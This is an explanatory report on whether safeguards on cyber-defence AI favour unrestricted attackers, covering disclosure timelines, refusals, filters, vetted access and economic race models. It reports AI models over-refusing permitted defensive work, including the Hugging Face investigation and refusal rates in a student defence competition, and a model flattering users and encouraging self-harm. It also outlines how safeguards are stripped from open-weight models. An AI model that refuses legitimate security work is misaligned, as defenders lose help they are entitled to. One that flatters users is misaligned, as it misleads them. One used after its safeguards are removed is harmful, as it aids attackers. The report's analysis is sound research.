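# Whether safeguards on cyber-defence AI give unrestricted attackers an advantage

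## The dispute, and how software flaws are found, fixed and exploited

AI models that can read and write computer code can also find security flaws in it. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to breach a system's security, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A model that helps a programmer repair a vulnerability can also help a criminal exploit it, so the companies behind the most capable models add safeguards, also called guardrails, that block, weaken or reroute requests the companies judge dangerous. A refusal occurs when a model or filter denies all or part of a request.

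Safeguards hinder some attackers and some defenders, but an attacker may have the option of an unrestricted model, meaning one that runs without effective safeguards, whoever made it. Through 2026 security firms, AI developers and policy researchers have argued over whether this gives attackers an advantage. In the best-known example, from July, a commercial AI assistant refused to help staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigate a break-in. Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, say the assistant refused because the material the investigators needed to examine looked too much like instructions for an attack.

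Most security work looks similar whether its purpose is defence or attack. People looking for vulnerabilities read code the same way whether they intend to fix the flaws or exploit them. To confirm that a suspected vulnerability is real, a tester often has to trigger it, which means writing at least the beginnings of an exploit. The simplest way to check a fix is to run the exploit again and see that it fails. Milner and Weinberger point out that the difference often depends on who issues a command, which system they control and what authority they have, rather than on the command itself. A typed request includes little of that context. Attackers can also claim to have permission, and Milner and Weinberger accept that no developer can take such claims at face value.

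OpenAI also acknowledges in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge, and that no system can rule out misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

### From discovery to repair

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers deal with reports of vulnerabilities. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The whole process can take a long time, as an invented example illustrates. A volunteer maintains a small open-source library that reads scanned documents. A company has built the library into the records software it sells, and a regional hospital uses that software. The library contains a vulnerability,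 a mistake that could let an outsider into the hospital's systems. Fixing it requires a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability.

| Day | What happens | Where an attacker can get ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher finds the vulnerability. | An attacker may have found it earlier. |
| 3 | The researcher reports it privately to the maintainer. | Someone else may find it while the report waits. |
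| 10 | The maintainer confirms that it is real and moves it up the queue. | No user has any protection yet. |
| 24 | The maintainer releases a patch. | Every older copy in use is still vulnerable. |
| 60 | The records company ships an update that contains the patch. | Until now its customers had nothing to install. |
| 69 | The researcher discloses the vulnerability publicly. | Attackers who had missed it now know that it exists. |
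| 110 | The hospital installs the update. | Customers who have not installed it remain open to attack. |

Two of these intervals come from practice. *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a progress report on a scheme in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave a restricted model to organisations that build critical software. It gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious bug found by that model. It also describes the industry convention that the finder discloses a vulnerability 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if one arrives sooner. Google's Project Zero, which searches for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a bug and, if they meet the deadline, allows 30 more days for users to install the fix. These conventions are changing, and Anthropic has published new timelines for vulnerabilities it reports from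 1 January 2027, though its 90-day deadline applies until then.

Before day 24, the danger is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when attackers learn of it or use it. The researcher's silence helps only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw. AI makes such independent discovery, known as rediscovery, more likely because many parties can now search the same code cheaply. Forescout, a security company that found new vulnerabilities with openly available models, has warned that it is no longer safe to assume a vulnerability can wait months for coordinated disclosure.

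A patch exists from day 24, but the hospital's system goes without it for another 86 days. This delay between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, drew attention to its early part, which he named the "upstream patch gap", when the original developer has a fix but the companies that build on the code have not yet passed it on. This part lasts 36 days in the example, and the hospital can do nothing to shorten it. The remaining 50 days may reflect caution rather than negligence, since administrators test patches before installing them in case a patch breaks a working system. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024.

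Another common measure, time to exploit, runs from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first. If attackers first used the flaw on day 40, the time to exploit would be minus 29 days, even though the maintainer had released a patch 16 days before the attack. A negative figure therefore does not prove that attackers had a zero-day. The distinction would have made no difference to the hospital, which had no update to install until day 60.

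### The defenders

Several quite different kinds of people work along that timeline, and they want different things from an AI model.

Software maintainers write and repair code. They need help finding mistakes, reproducing the ones that others report and checking that repairs work. Some are volunteers, like the one in the example, and others are employees who fix their own firm's product, which tends to go faster. Anthropic says that business customers of its code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code and did not depend on outside volunteers.

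Security testers attack systems with the owner's permission. In penetration testing they try to break in to learn whether anyone could, and in red teaming they act as an adversary. Clients often pay for a working exploit, so testers' requests most closely resemble those that safeguards are meant to block.

Security operations teams watch an organisation's networks day to day. They sort alerts, take malware apart to see what it does and write rules for detecting it. Incident responders take over once someone has broken in. They must quickly reconstruct what the intruder did, working from the intruder's own commands and tools, and shut the intruder out.

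Most organisations never look for vulnerabilities themselves and install what their suppliers send. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organizations", which run critical systems, underinvest in security and compete with richer employers for the few people who understand it. They will rarely ask an AI for anything a safeguard would block. Safeguards affect them indirectly, by slowing the people who write their patches or the people who want to break in.

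### How developers restrict their models

A guarded model is one that its developer offers with safeguards in force. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the industry body for large AI developers, lists the safeguards and openly describes their weaknesses. Three kinds of safeguard matter to a defender who needs an answer from the model.

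Trained refusals are part of the model itself. Developers train the model on examples of suitable answers to security questions, then reward it for the answers that human or AI graders prefer, until it explains how a class of attack works and how to prevent it but declines to build one. These refusals apply to everyone who uses the model, including people who download it. However, according to the Forum, this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, and further training can undo it.

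Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Some are language models, and others are small classifiers that monitor the main model's internal activity. When a filter flags a request, OpenAI may block the answer, route the request to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Filters run on the provider's servers, so they affect anyone who uses a hosted service, whether through a chat window or a company's own software. The main difficulty for filters is lack of context. The Forum says that telling malicious requests from legitimate ones in this field often requires knowing who is asking and what kind of system they are targeting. A filter that sees only the text can block an incident responder's question that the model would otherwise have answered.

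Access tiers relax some of these limits for particular users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lays out the three levels that the company had in place in May 2026:

- The default model, with standard safeguards, was for general use. The hospital's office staff would have met this one.
- Defenders whom OpenAI had vetted got the same model with fewer filter refusals, for code review, malware analysis, patch checking and similar work. That suits maintainers, security operations teams and incident responders. Safeguards still blocked requests for things like credential theft or attacks on third parties' systems.
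- A limited group got GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for authorised red teaming and penetration testing, under stronger identity checks and monitoring.

The levels differ mostly in what the model is permitted to do. OpenAI says it trained the first version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary model on every test of cyber skill. This kind of arrangement, called vetted access, gives fuller use of a model's cyber abilities to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The checking is hard to do well. The Forum notes that impostors can fabricate credentials, insiders can misuse their access, and small organisations may lack the staff to satisfy a strict vetting process, which would shut out some of the defenders with the fewest alternatives.

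A developer could in principle avoid this by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Forum regards methods for removing abilities as largely experimental. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering a model's training data can limit offensive hacking skills at all when they are so entangled with defensive ones.

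### Models that anyone can download

Filters and access tiers work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces) and run it on their own machines, and the developer then can't control how they use it.

Casper and colleagues explain why. A user can leave out any filter that came with the model and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer cannot watch for misuse, because requests no longer pass through its servers. It also cannot recall the model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom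 work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, acknowledge the same problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They write that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after release.

This does not give every criminal an expert assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated attackers. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups.

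"Open-weight" and "unrestricted" also mean different things. A downloaded model refuses what it was trained to refuse until someone alters it, and a closed model becomes unrestricted when its developer switches the safeguards off for a test. Open weights also help defenders, and Tse and colleagues count vulnerability research and incident response on a defender's own machines among the benefits. Anyone who says that attackers have an advantage here therefore has to explain why defenders cannot download the same models.

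### Three positions

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network-equipment company Cisco, replies that most defenders have neither the hardware nor the specialists to run their own AI, so they rent it from a few large providers and accept the providers' rules. Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that arises when safeguards meant to protect the general public obstruct legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the job by hand. Attackers avoid this penalty because they can pick a model that does not refuse. Talos would keep safeguards but let the organisation that uses the model control them. It suggests several ways to do this, from buying hardware to keeping a less restricted fallback model for requests that the main one refuses. Talos supports its case with reasoning and the Hugging Face incident, but does not measure how much time defenders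 lose.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, reach a similar view through economics. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers had to choose between a few valuable targets and crude attacks on many. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) make it cheap to tailor attacks to thousands of targets, so even a low success rate is profitable. Zhuo and colleagues argue that training-data controls, trained refusals, filters and access rules all fail against someone who controls their own model. They conclude that defenders need offensive agents to learn what will be attacked next. Their proposal is more cautious than the title suggests: they would grade offensive agents by ability, confine them to audited and isolated test networks, and release only defensive agents trained on what the offensive ones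 find.

OpenAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, hold that safeguards can favour defenders if the right people are exempted from them. The IAPS report *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) named this idea differential access, which means shaping who can use cyber-capable AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. Its approaches range from "Promote Access" through "Manage Access" to "Deny by Default", becoming stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous, but even the strictest gives defenders priority. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about eight months, which gives defenders with early access time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally good tool. They also warn that this time will help little unless someone turns the models into usable tools and gets them, along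 with trained people, to organisations such as hospitals. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) judges AI companies' own access programmes important but too limited in scope, and calls for the US government to extend them.

Others think that slow repair limits defenders more than restricted access does. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The number is low partly because most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and Anthropic thinks it missed some of the patches. But the company also calls the low number a genuine problem, and has since said that it will steadily move its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. Aspen Digital,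 a technology policy group, wrote in the summer of 2026 that "vulnerability discovery has stopped being the constraint." People who agree on this can still disagree about access. Anthropic kept its strongest model restricted at the time. Aspen Digital expects restrictions to matter less as open-weight models catch up, and would rather give critical infrastructure both the models and the people to check their output.

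### What losing ground would mean

Talos advises organisations to start by auditing their refusal rate, the share of requests that a model turns down. This rate measures how often a model refuses defenders, but not whether they are losing ground to attackers, because some refusals cause much longer delays than others. An analyst who gets a refusal might finish the job with another tool ten minutes later, while a refusal that holds up a patch for a week delays the fix for everyone who depends on it.

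In the invented timeline, if attackers have a working exploit on day 40 and the hospital installs its update on day 110, the hospital is open to attack for 70 days. If safeguards delay the repair by *d* days and the attackers by *a* days, the exposure becomes 70 + *d* − *a* days. When *d* is 5, the exposure grows to 75 days if *a* is 0 but shrinks to 55 if *a* is 20, regardless of how many of the defenders' requests were refused. Talos in effect maintains that *a* is close to zero. Supporters of vetted access think that delaying attackers is worthwhile and that vetting can reduce *d*. Those who stress repair would point out that both delays may be small compared with the months between discovery and installation.

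Exposure is only part of the risk, because an intruder who gets in may stay for an hour or a month. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) studied a mathematical model of attacks on AI systems and found that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. For software generally, too, how often attackers get in and how long they stay need separate measures.

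Defenders would be losing ground if attackers exploited a growing share of vulnerabilities before the affected systems were patched, if organisations took longer to detect and remove intruders, or if attacks caused greater losses of money and data and more disruption to services. Some data on these measures already exists. Google Project Zero publishes a table of its own reports with columns for the date of the report, the date of the fix and the first user device known to have received it. Aspen Digital cites a rise from 32 to 43 days in the median time to fully resolve a vulnerability in the US government's catalogue of those known to be exploited. That slowdown means defenders lost ground, but it does not show that safeguards contributed, because the number of vulnerabilities awaiting repair has also risen, and refusals can only explain delays in work that someone asked a model with safeguards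 to do.

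## Economic models of the race between attackers and defenders

Economists and security researchers have built simple mathematical models of the contest between people who exploit vulnerabilities and people who fix them. These models can be used to calculate how much more often attackers win if a safeguard slows defenders by a given amount, and how much the safeguard would have to slow attackers to make up for it. The answers vary a great deal with the assumptions, and few of the numbers in the models come from records of real attacks.

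### When more searching helps defenders

The offence-defence balance describes how much attackers and defenders must each spend to prevail over the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it shifts when both sides spend more. In their model of zero-days, a defender's software contains *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker keeps only the flaws that the defender missed, which on average number

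*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

Suppose there are 100 vulnerabilities. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable zero-days, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has only 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term "saturation" for the last stage, when the defender has found nearly every vulnerability.

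The same formula quantifies the effect of a safeguard. The table shows what happens if a safeguard cuts the defender's finds by 10%, and how much it would have to cut the attacker's finds to offset the harm.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Attacker's zero-days | After a 10% cut to the defender's finds | Cut to the attacker's finds that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 1% |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 | 9% |
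| 90 | 9 | 17.1 | 47% |

Restricting defenders has almost no effect when both sides search little, but it nearly doubles the attacker's stock of vulnerabilities when search is close to saturation. If AI is moving software towards saturation, the restriction helps attackers more as models improve.

Researchers disagree about whether AI is doing that. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new vulnerabilities appear during the contest, and they acknowledge that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. In the earlier *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs that software runs out of flaws as people find them, and could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant for long periods. On that evidence, saturation could be very far away. Chauvin, who co-wrote a review of Claude Mythos Preview,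 the restricted model that Anthropic gave to makers of critical software, is more hopeful. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin's personal best guess is that the model and earlier methods found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they covered. Chauvin invites others in security to challenge this estimate.

The last few flaws may also take a disproportionate effort to find. Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing will eventually cover every attack on a finite system if each open flaw keeps some chance of being found and repairs work and last. But if each test turns up one of 100 flaws at random, including flaws already fixed, their formula gives an average of 519 tests to find them all, with more than half spent on the last ten. If the system keeps growing, each flaw is still eventually repaired, but there may never be a time when no flaws are open.

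Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the vulnerabilities one side finds are unrelated to those the other side finds. If the two sets overlap more than chance would predict, the defender does better. Garfinkel, Dafoe and Chauvin think AI could increase this overlap, since two people who run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities. However, Chauvin cautions that with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds programs large numbers of automatically generated inputs, attackers deliberately look at the parts of a program that nobody has fuzzed. Safeguards might also reduce the overlap if they leave defenders and attackers using different models.

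Data on how often separate parties find the same vulnerabilities would test this assumption. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* provided early data of this kind on zero-days, which Garfinkel and Dafoe read as inconclusive evidence that overlap is low. The study dates from 2017, so it can't establish how much the vulnerabilities found by two AI models overlap.

A larger gap in the model is that it counts finding a flaw as fixing it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) objects that the later, favourable stage never arrives for trailing-edge organisations. It cites UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. For an organisation that never installs the fix, *D* is effectively zero however many flaws the vendor has found.

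### A race in which the attacker decides how hard to try

Majumdar and Chavan's main model, from October 2026, separates discovery from repair and lets the attacker respond to both. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing its own. Here the defender commits first. Five quantities determine the outcome:

- *m* is the rate at which the defender finds and neutralises a vulnerability before anyone has used it.
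- *μ* is the rate at which the defender repairs the system after a compromise, so an average compromise lasts 1/*μ*.
- *v* is what the attacker gains for each unit of time that the exploit stays usable.
- *r* is the attacker's search productivity, the rate of discovery for each unit of effort.
- *c_A* is what the attacker pays for each unit of effort.

Both sides look for the same vulnerability. If the attacker puts in effort *a*, it finds the flaw at rate *ra*, and its chance of getting there before the defender is *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). Winning is worth *v*/*μ* on average, because the exploit earns *v* per unit of time until the repair. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

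(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c_A* *a*.

Each extra unit of effort costs the same but adds less to the chance of winning, so there is a single best level of effort. At that level the probability of compromise is

1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*), where *θ* = *vr*/*c_A*.

The quantity *θ* measures how attractive searching is to an attacker. When *mμ* is at least *θ*, the defence is good enough that the attacker does best not to search at all, and the probability of compromise is zero.

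Two of the model's definitions limit what it can show about safeguards. Repair means recovery after a break-in, which is closer to incident response than to releasing a patch. The system under attack is an AI system, which people attack through prompts, documents and connected tools. The algebra of the race is not specific to AI systems, but applying it to ordinary software goes beyond the paper. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameter values as illustrative rather than calibrated to attack data.

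In another illustrative example, suppose *mμ*/*θ* starts at 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so attackers succeed 20% of the time. The last column gives the expected time under compromise for each vulnerability, in multiples of the original average repair time.

| Change | *mμ*/*θ* | Probability of compromise | Expected time under compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Discovery falls by 12% | 0.56 | 25% | 0.25 |
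| Repair rate halves | 0.32 | 43% | 0.87 |
| Discovery falls by 12%, attackers' costs rise by 14% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.20 |

The halving looks worse partly because it is a much bigger cut. Equal percentage cuts to *m* and *μ* would raise the probability equally, since *m* and *μ* affect it only through their product. Slower repair also lets each intruder stay longer, which does additional harm.

Much of the damage comes from attackers increasing their effort. If their effort stayed fixed, a 12% loss of discovery would raise the probability only to about 22%. Because the race is now easier to win, they put in about 17% more effort, which raises the probability to 25%. When repair slows, the whole increase comes from extra effort. An exploit that will last twice as long justifies a longer search, so attackers roughly triple their search effort.

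### What would cancel a loss

In the last row of the table, the safeguard also makes attacks more expensive. A higher *c_A* lowers *θ*, and the defender breaks even when *θ* falls by the same proportion as *m*. If discovery falls by a fraction *x*, attackers' costs must therefore rise by *x*/(1 − *x*), which is about 14% for a 12% loss and 100% for a 50% loss. A safeguard that made attackers' searches 12% less productive would also offset a 12% loss.

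This trade-off looks fairly mild if all attackers use the guarded model, and supporters of safeguards could reasonably say that a filter that blocks exploit requests adds more than 14% to those attackers' costs. If half of the attackers have an unrestricted model that works just as well, the other half's costs must rise by about 28% to bring the average back to 20%, provided none of them switch. In algebraic terms, Cisco Talos's position is that if everyone has such a model, the safeguard adds nothing to *c_A* and nothing offsets the defenders' loss.

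Slower repair is harder to offset. If repair speed halves, doubling attackers' costs restores the 20% probability, but each compromise still lasts twice as long, so attackers' costs would have to rise about two and a half times to restore the expected time under compromise.

A refusal rate cannot be put into the formula in place of a loss of discovery. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 22.7% of requests for vulnerability assessment, but *m* need not have fallen by 22.7%. Estimating the loss also requires knowing what share of defenders' discovery depends on the guarded model and how much of the refused work they never complete another way. If half of discovery uses the model, the model refuses a fifth of that work, and defenders never complete 30% of the refused work, *m* falls by 3% and the probability of compromise rises from 20% to about 21%. The loss could exceed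 the refusal rate if the model helps with routine steps but refuses the one on which a finding depends. Refusals during an investigation reduce *μ* instead of *m*.

In another version of the model, the defender decides how much discovery and repair to buy. Attackers may then go on attacking because stopping them would cost the defender more than the attacks do. As long as the defender buys some of both and attacks continue, the break-even ratio becomes one to one, so a safeguard that makes discovery 12% more expensive must also make attackers' searches 12% more expensive to leave the probability unchanged.

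The result depends on Majumdar and Chavan's assumption that attackers observe the defender's abilities, calculate the best response and pay for all their effort up front. People who rent AI by the hour or by the word can stop paying once the race is over. If attackers could do that, their best choice would be to search as hard as possible when *vr*/*μ* exceeds *c_A* and not to search at all otherwise. The defender's discovery rate would still affect who wins the race, but it would no longer deter attackers from entering. To choose between these versions, researchers would need to know whether attackers search less when a target's defences improve, and how much they spend to find one usable exploit with guarded and with unrestricted models.

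### Discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks

Majumdar and Chavan model one vulnerability at a time, so the defender never has a queue. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a queue of vulnerabilities waiting to be patched. Vulnerabilities appear at a steady average rate, and the defender takes a random time to discover each one, then patches them in order of discovery. Meanwhile, attackers arrive independently at each unpatched flaw and leave after exploiting it. Each attacker working on a flaw also attracts others, so their number can grow exponentially.

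Cosandal and colleagues calculate the average number of times a vulnerability is exploited before its patch is complete. This average is finite only if attackers' net growth rate is below both the defender's discovery rate and its spare patching capacity (the rate at which it can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear). Otherwise the average is infinite, because a few flaws go undiscovered or unpatched for so long, and attract so many attackers, that they raise it without limit.

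The first two rows of the table are Cosandal and colleagues' own example. The other two apply their formula to a small constraint on defenders.

| Scenario | Attackers' net growth | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubles both sides' abilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no limit |
| Discovery falls by 12% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 45 |
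| Patching falls by 5% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | no limit |

Losing 12% of discovery increases the number of exploits by about a third. The number is much more sensitive to lost patching capacity, because the defender can patch 1 flaw per unit of time while 0.8 arrive, so losing 5% of that capacity removes a quarter of what is spare. The break-even is also very different from the one in the Stackelberg model. Slowing attackers' arrival and recruitment by about 2.5% cancels the 12% loss of discovery, because small changes in attackers' growth have large effects so close to the limit. Cancelling the 5% loss of patching takes a slowdown of about 10%.

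Cosandal and colleagues stress the doubling example, in which AI improves attack and defence by the same factor, yet the number of exploits per flaw goes from 34 to unlimited. Patching has become fast enough, but discovery is now slower than patching and attackers have overtaken it. They conclude that defenders need to improve both discovery and patching. If the two draw on one budget and cost the same per unit, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to spare patching capacity.

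That example depends on what they hold constant. AI doubles the rate at which attackers recruit others, but not the rate at which they finish and leave, so net growth nearly quadruples while the defender's discovery rate only doubles. If attackers also exploited and left twice as fast, the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, well below the baseline. The sharp boundary arises because the model lets the number of attackers grow without limit. In Cosandal and colleagues' second version, interest in a flaw fades with time, and the average stays finite as long as the patching queue is stable. Weekly counts of the separate groups exploiting a vulnerability after its first use would show which version is closer to reality. The comparison would also need dates of discovery and of patch installation, since in this model a patch ends the danger everywhere at once.

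*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a similar queue model but reaches the more surprising conclusion that finding flaws faster can make an organisation less safe. In the model, new flaws keep appearing, each organisation has a fixed capacity for repair, and AI multiplies the rate of discovery by up to ten. Once findings arrive faster than teams can deal with them, the backlog grows, staff get worse at picking out the dangerous ones, and simulated intrusions spread further through connected systems. If this were right, a safeguard that slowed defenders' searches might help them.

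Faghani's result follows largely from treating only known, unrepaired vulnerabilities as dangerous. Flaws that the defender has yet to find carry no risk in the equations, so the model omits attackers who find them first. Records of how many attacks used flaws that defenders had not yet discovered would show how much this leaves out. The paper's treatment of limited capacity is more solid. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, 2026) similarly argues that open-source maintainers do not automatically gain time or money for checking reports when AI multiplies the reports they receive. In Faghani's simulation of a network with a few heavily connected hubs and discovery running at eight times its normal rate, doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, while separating the systems from one another left 0.83. Faghani's abstract nevertheless ranks separation ahead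 of faster repair for such networks.

With queues included, the simple break-even for safeguards also depends on which stage of defence is slower. If discovery is slower, a refusal that delays a finding slows defenders down. If findings already wait months for a patch, the same refusal may have almost no effect, but one that delays writing or testing patches can slow defenders a great deal.

### How attackers' AI erodes defensive AI

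In the models so far, a unit of defensive work keeps its value whatever attackers do. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) drops that assumption. If a defender gets good at detecting intrusions, attackers use AI to evade detection, and if it gets good at sorting alerts, they flood it with alerts. Attackers' AI therefore both strengthens attacks against everyone and reduces what each unit of the defender's AI achieves. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount.

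An illustrative calculation with Bono's formula shows both effects. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time when neither side uses AI. The defender deploys AI that doubles the weight of defence in the contest, and the attackers' success rate falls to 11%. Attackers then adopt AI that halves the effectiveness of the defender's new tools, which raises the rate to 14%. If the same AI also makes their attacks one and a half times as strong, the rate returns to 20%. The defender has paid for its AI and faces the same success rate as at the start, but without that AI the rate would now be 27%.

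Bono's "arms race ratio" divides the effect of one more unit of attacker AI by the effect of one more unit of defender AI, so a value above 1 means the attacker's unit changes the outcome more. Part of this ratio, the "erosion premium", is zero when the defender has no AI and grows with each unit the defender adds, because attackers have more to erode. More defensive AI still lowers the chance of a breach at any given level of attack, but it also gives attackers a stronger reason to invest.

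In this model, a constraint on defenders raises the probability of a breach modestly. When the defender adjusts its spending to the threat, that probability varies with the square root of the cost of defensive AI. A safeguard that made defensive AI 12% more expensive would therefore raise a 20% probability to about 21%, before attackers adjust. To cancel this increase, attackers' leverage, which is the strength of their attacks divided by the remaining effectiveness of the defender's tools, would have to fall by about 11%. A safeguard that kept AI from attackers would reduce leverage both by weakening their attacks and by leaving the defender's tools more effective. Bono doubts that AI in general can still be kept from attackers, since open models and rented services have already brought the cost of adopting it close to zero.

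The argument depends on how quickly attackers' AI wears down defences, which Bono infers from incentives rather than measurements. A direct test would follow one defensive tool after its release and compare how well it works against attackers who can adapt to it and attackers who can't. If it continued to work equally well against both, the erosion premium would be zero. The result probably varies by type of defensive work, since attackers can learn to avoid a detector, but a correct patch keeps working however clever they become. Bono accepts that defenders can shrink the discount by attacking and repairing their own systems, but argues that they can't remove it because each repair must avoid breaking something people rely on.

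The paper's central result is that an organisation with many systems to watch spreads its attention thinly, unless signs of an attack on one system help it to spot attacks on the others. Suppose the arms race ratio is 0.2 for a single system. With ten systems, a fixed capacity for handling signals and no sharing between systems, the ratio rises to 2, which favours the attacker. It falls to about 0.6 if each system gets a quarter of the benefit of the others' signals, and to 0.2 with full sharing. On these numbers, sharing matters far more than a 12% change in the price of AI. Bono treats the degree of sharing as given and leaves out the cost of achieving it. The relevant evidence would be detection rates before and after organisations pool their alerts.

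### Who is delayed

All of these models have either one attacker or many identical ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, divides the population into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders, and asks how long each group would take to get an adequate substitute for an AI model that its developer withholds. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding the model gives those adversaries an advantage in access. Under the baseline values, which Commey chose rather than measured, the average wait is 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

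With those values, 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year. Releasing the model at the start would have given one to the other 39% of those adversaries and the other 50% of defenders. This comparison favours release, but opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, would gain almost the full benefit. Commey therefore separates the friction that safeguards cause for legitimate work from the opportunistic misuse they deter. For a downloadable model, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove the safeguards, and so counts no benefit against them. The break-even then depends on whether deterring opportunistic attackers outweighs the friction for defenders. Depending on the values used, any of the four policies that Commey compares can be best, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions.

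In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue more firmly for giving defenders new AI models first. In their game, an AI developer decides when each side gets a new model, and the two sides then race over a set of vulnerabilities. The defender finishes only when users have installed the patch, while the attacker needs only a working exploit, which it can also derive from the patch. Giving both sides the same better model leaves this imbalance in place and can make the defender worse off. Giving it to the defender first helps, because the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' abilities. The finding that early access for defenders works best across the plausible range is only as reliable as the ability estimates, which came from a panel of language models. It also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole period.

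In Commey's model, early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before adversaries obtain a substitute. With eight months of early access and Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, defenders have about a 58% chance of finishing in time if deployment takes six months on average, and about a 78% chance if it takes three.

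## How often safeguards block defensive work

The economic models require an estimate of how much defensive work safeguards prevent. The public evidence consists of one detailed study of AI models from 2024, developers' own figures for their 2026 models, complaints from security professionals, and a few test scores for the same model under different safeguards.

### Refusals in a student competition

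The most detailed count of refusals comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Scale AI, an AI development and evaluation company. They analysed 2,390 single requests to AI models, and the replies, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems while professional testers attack them. Because everyone taking part had permission to be there, the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake.

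The three models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, though the paper does not state whether all three got the same requests.

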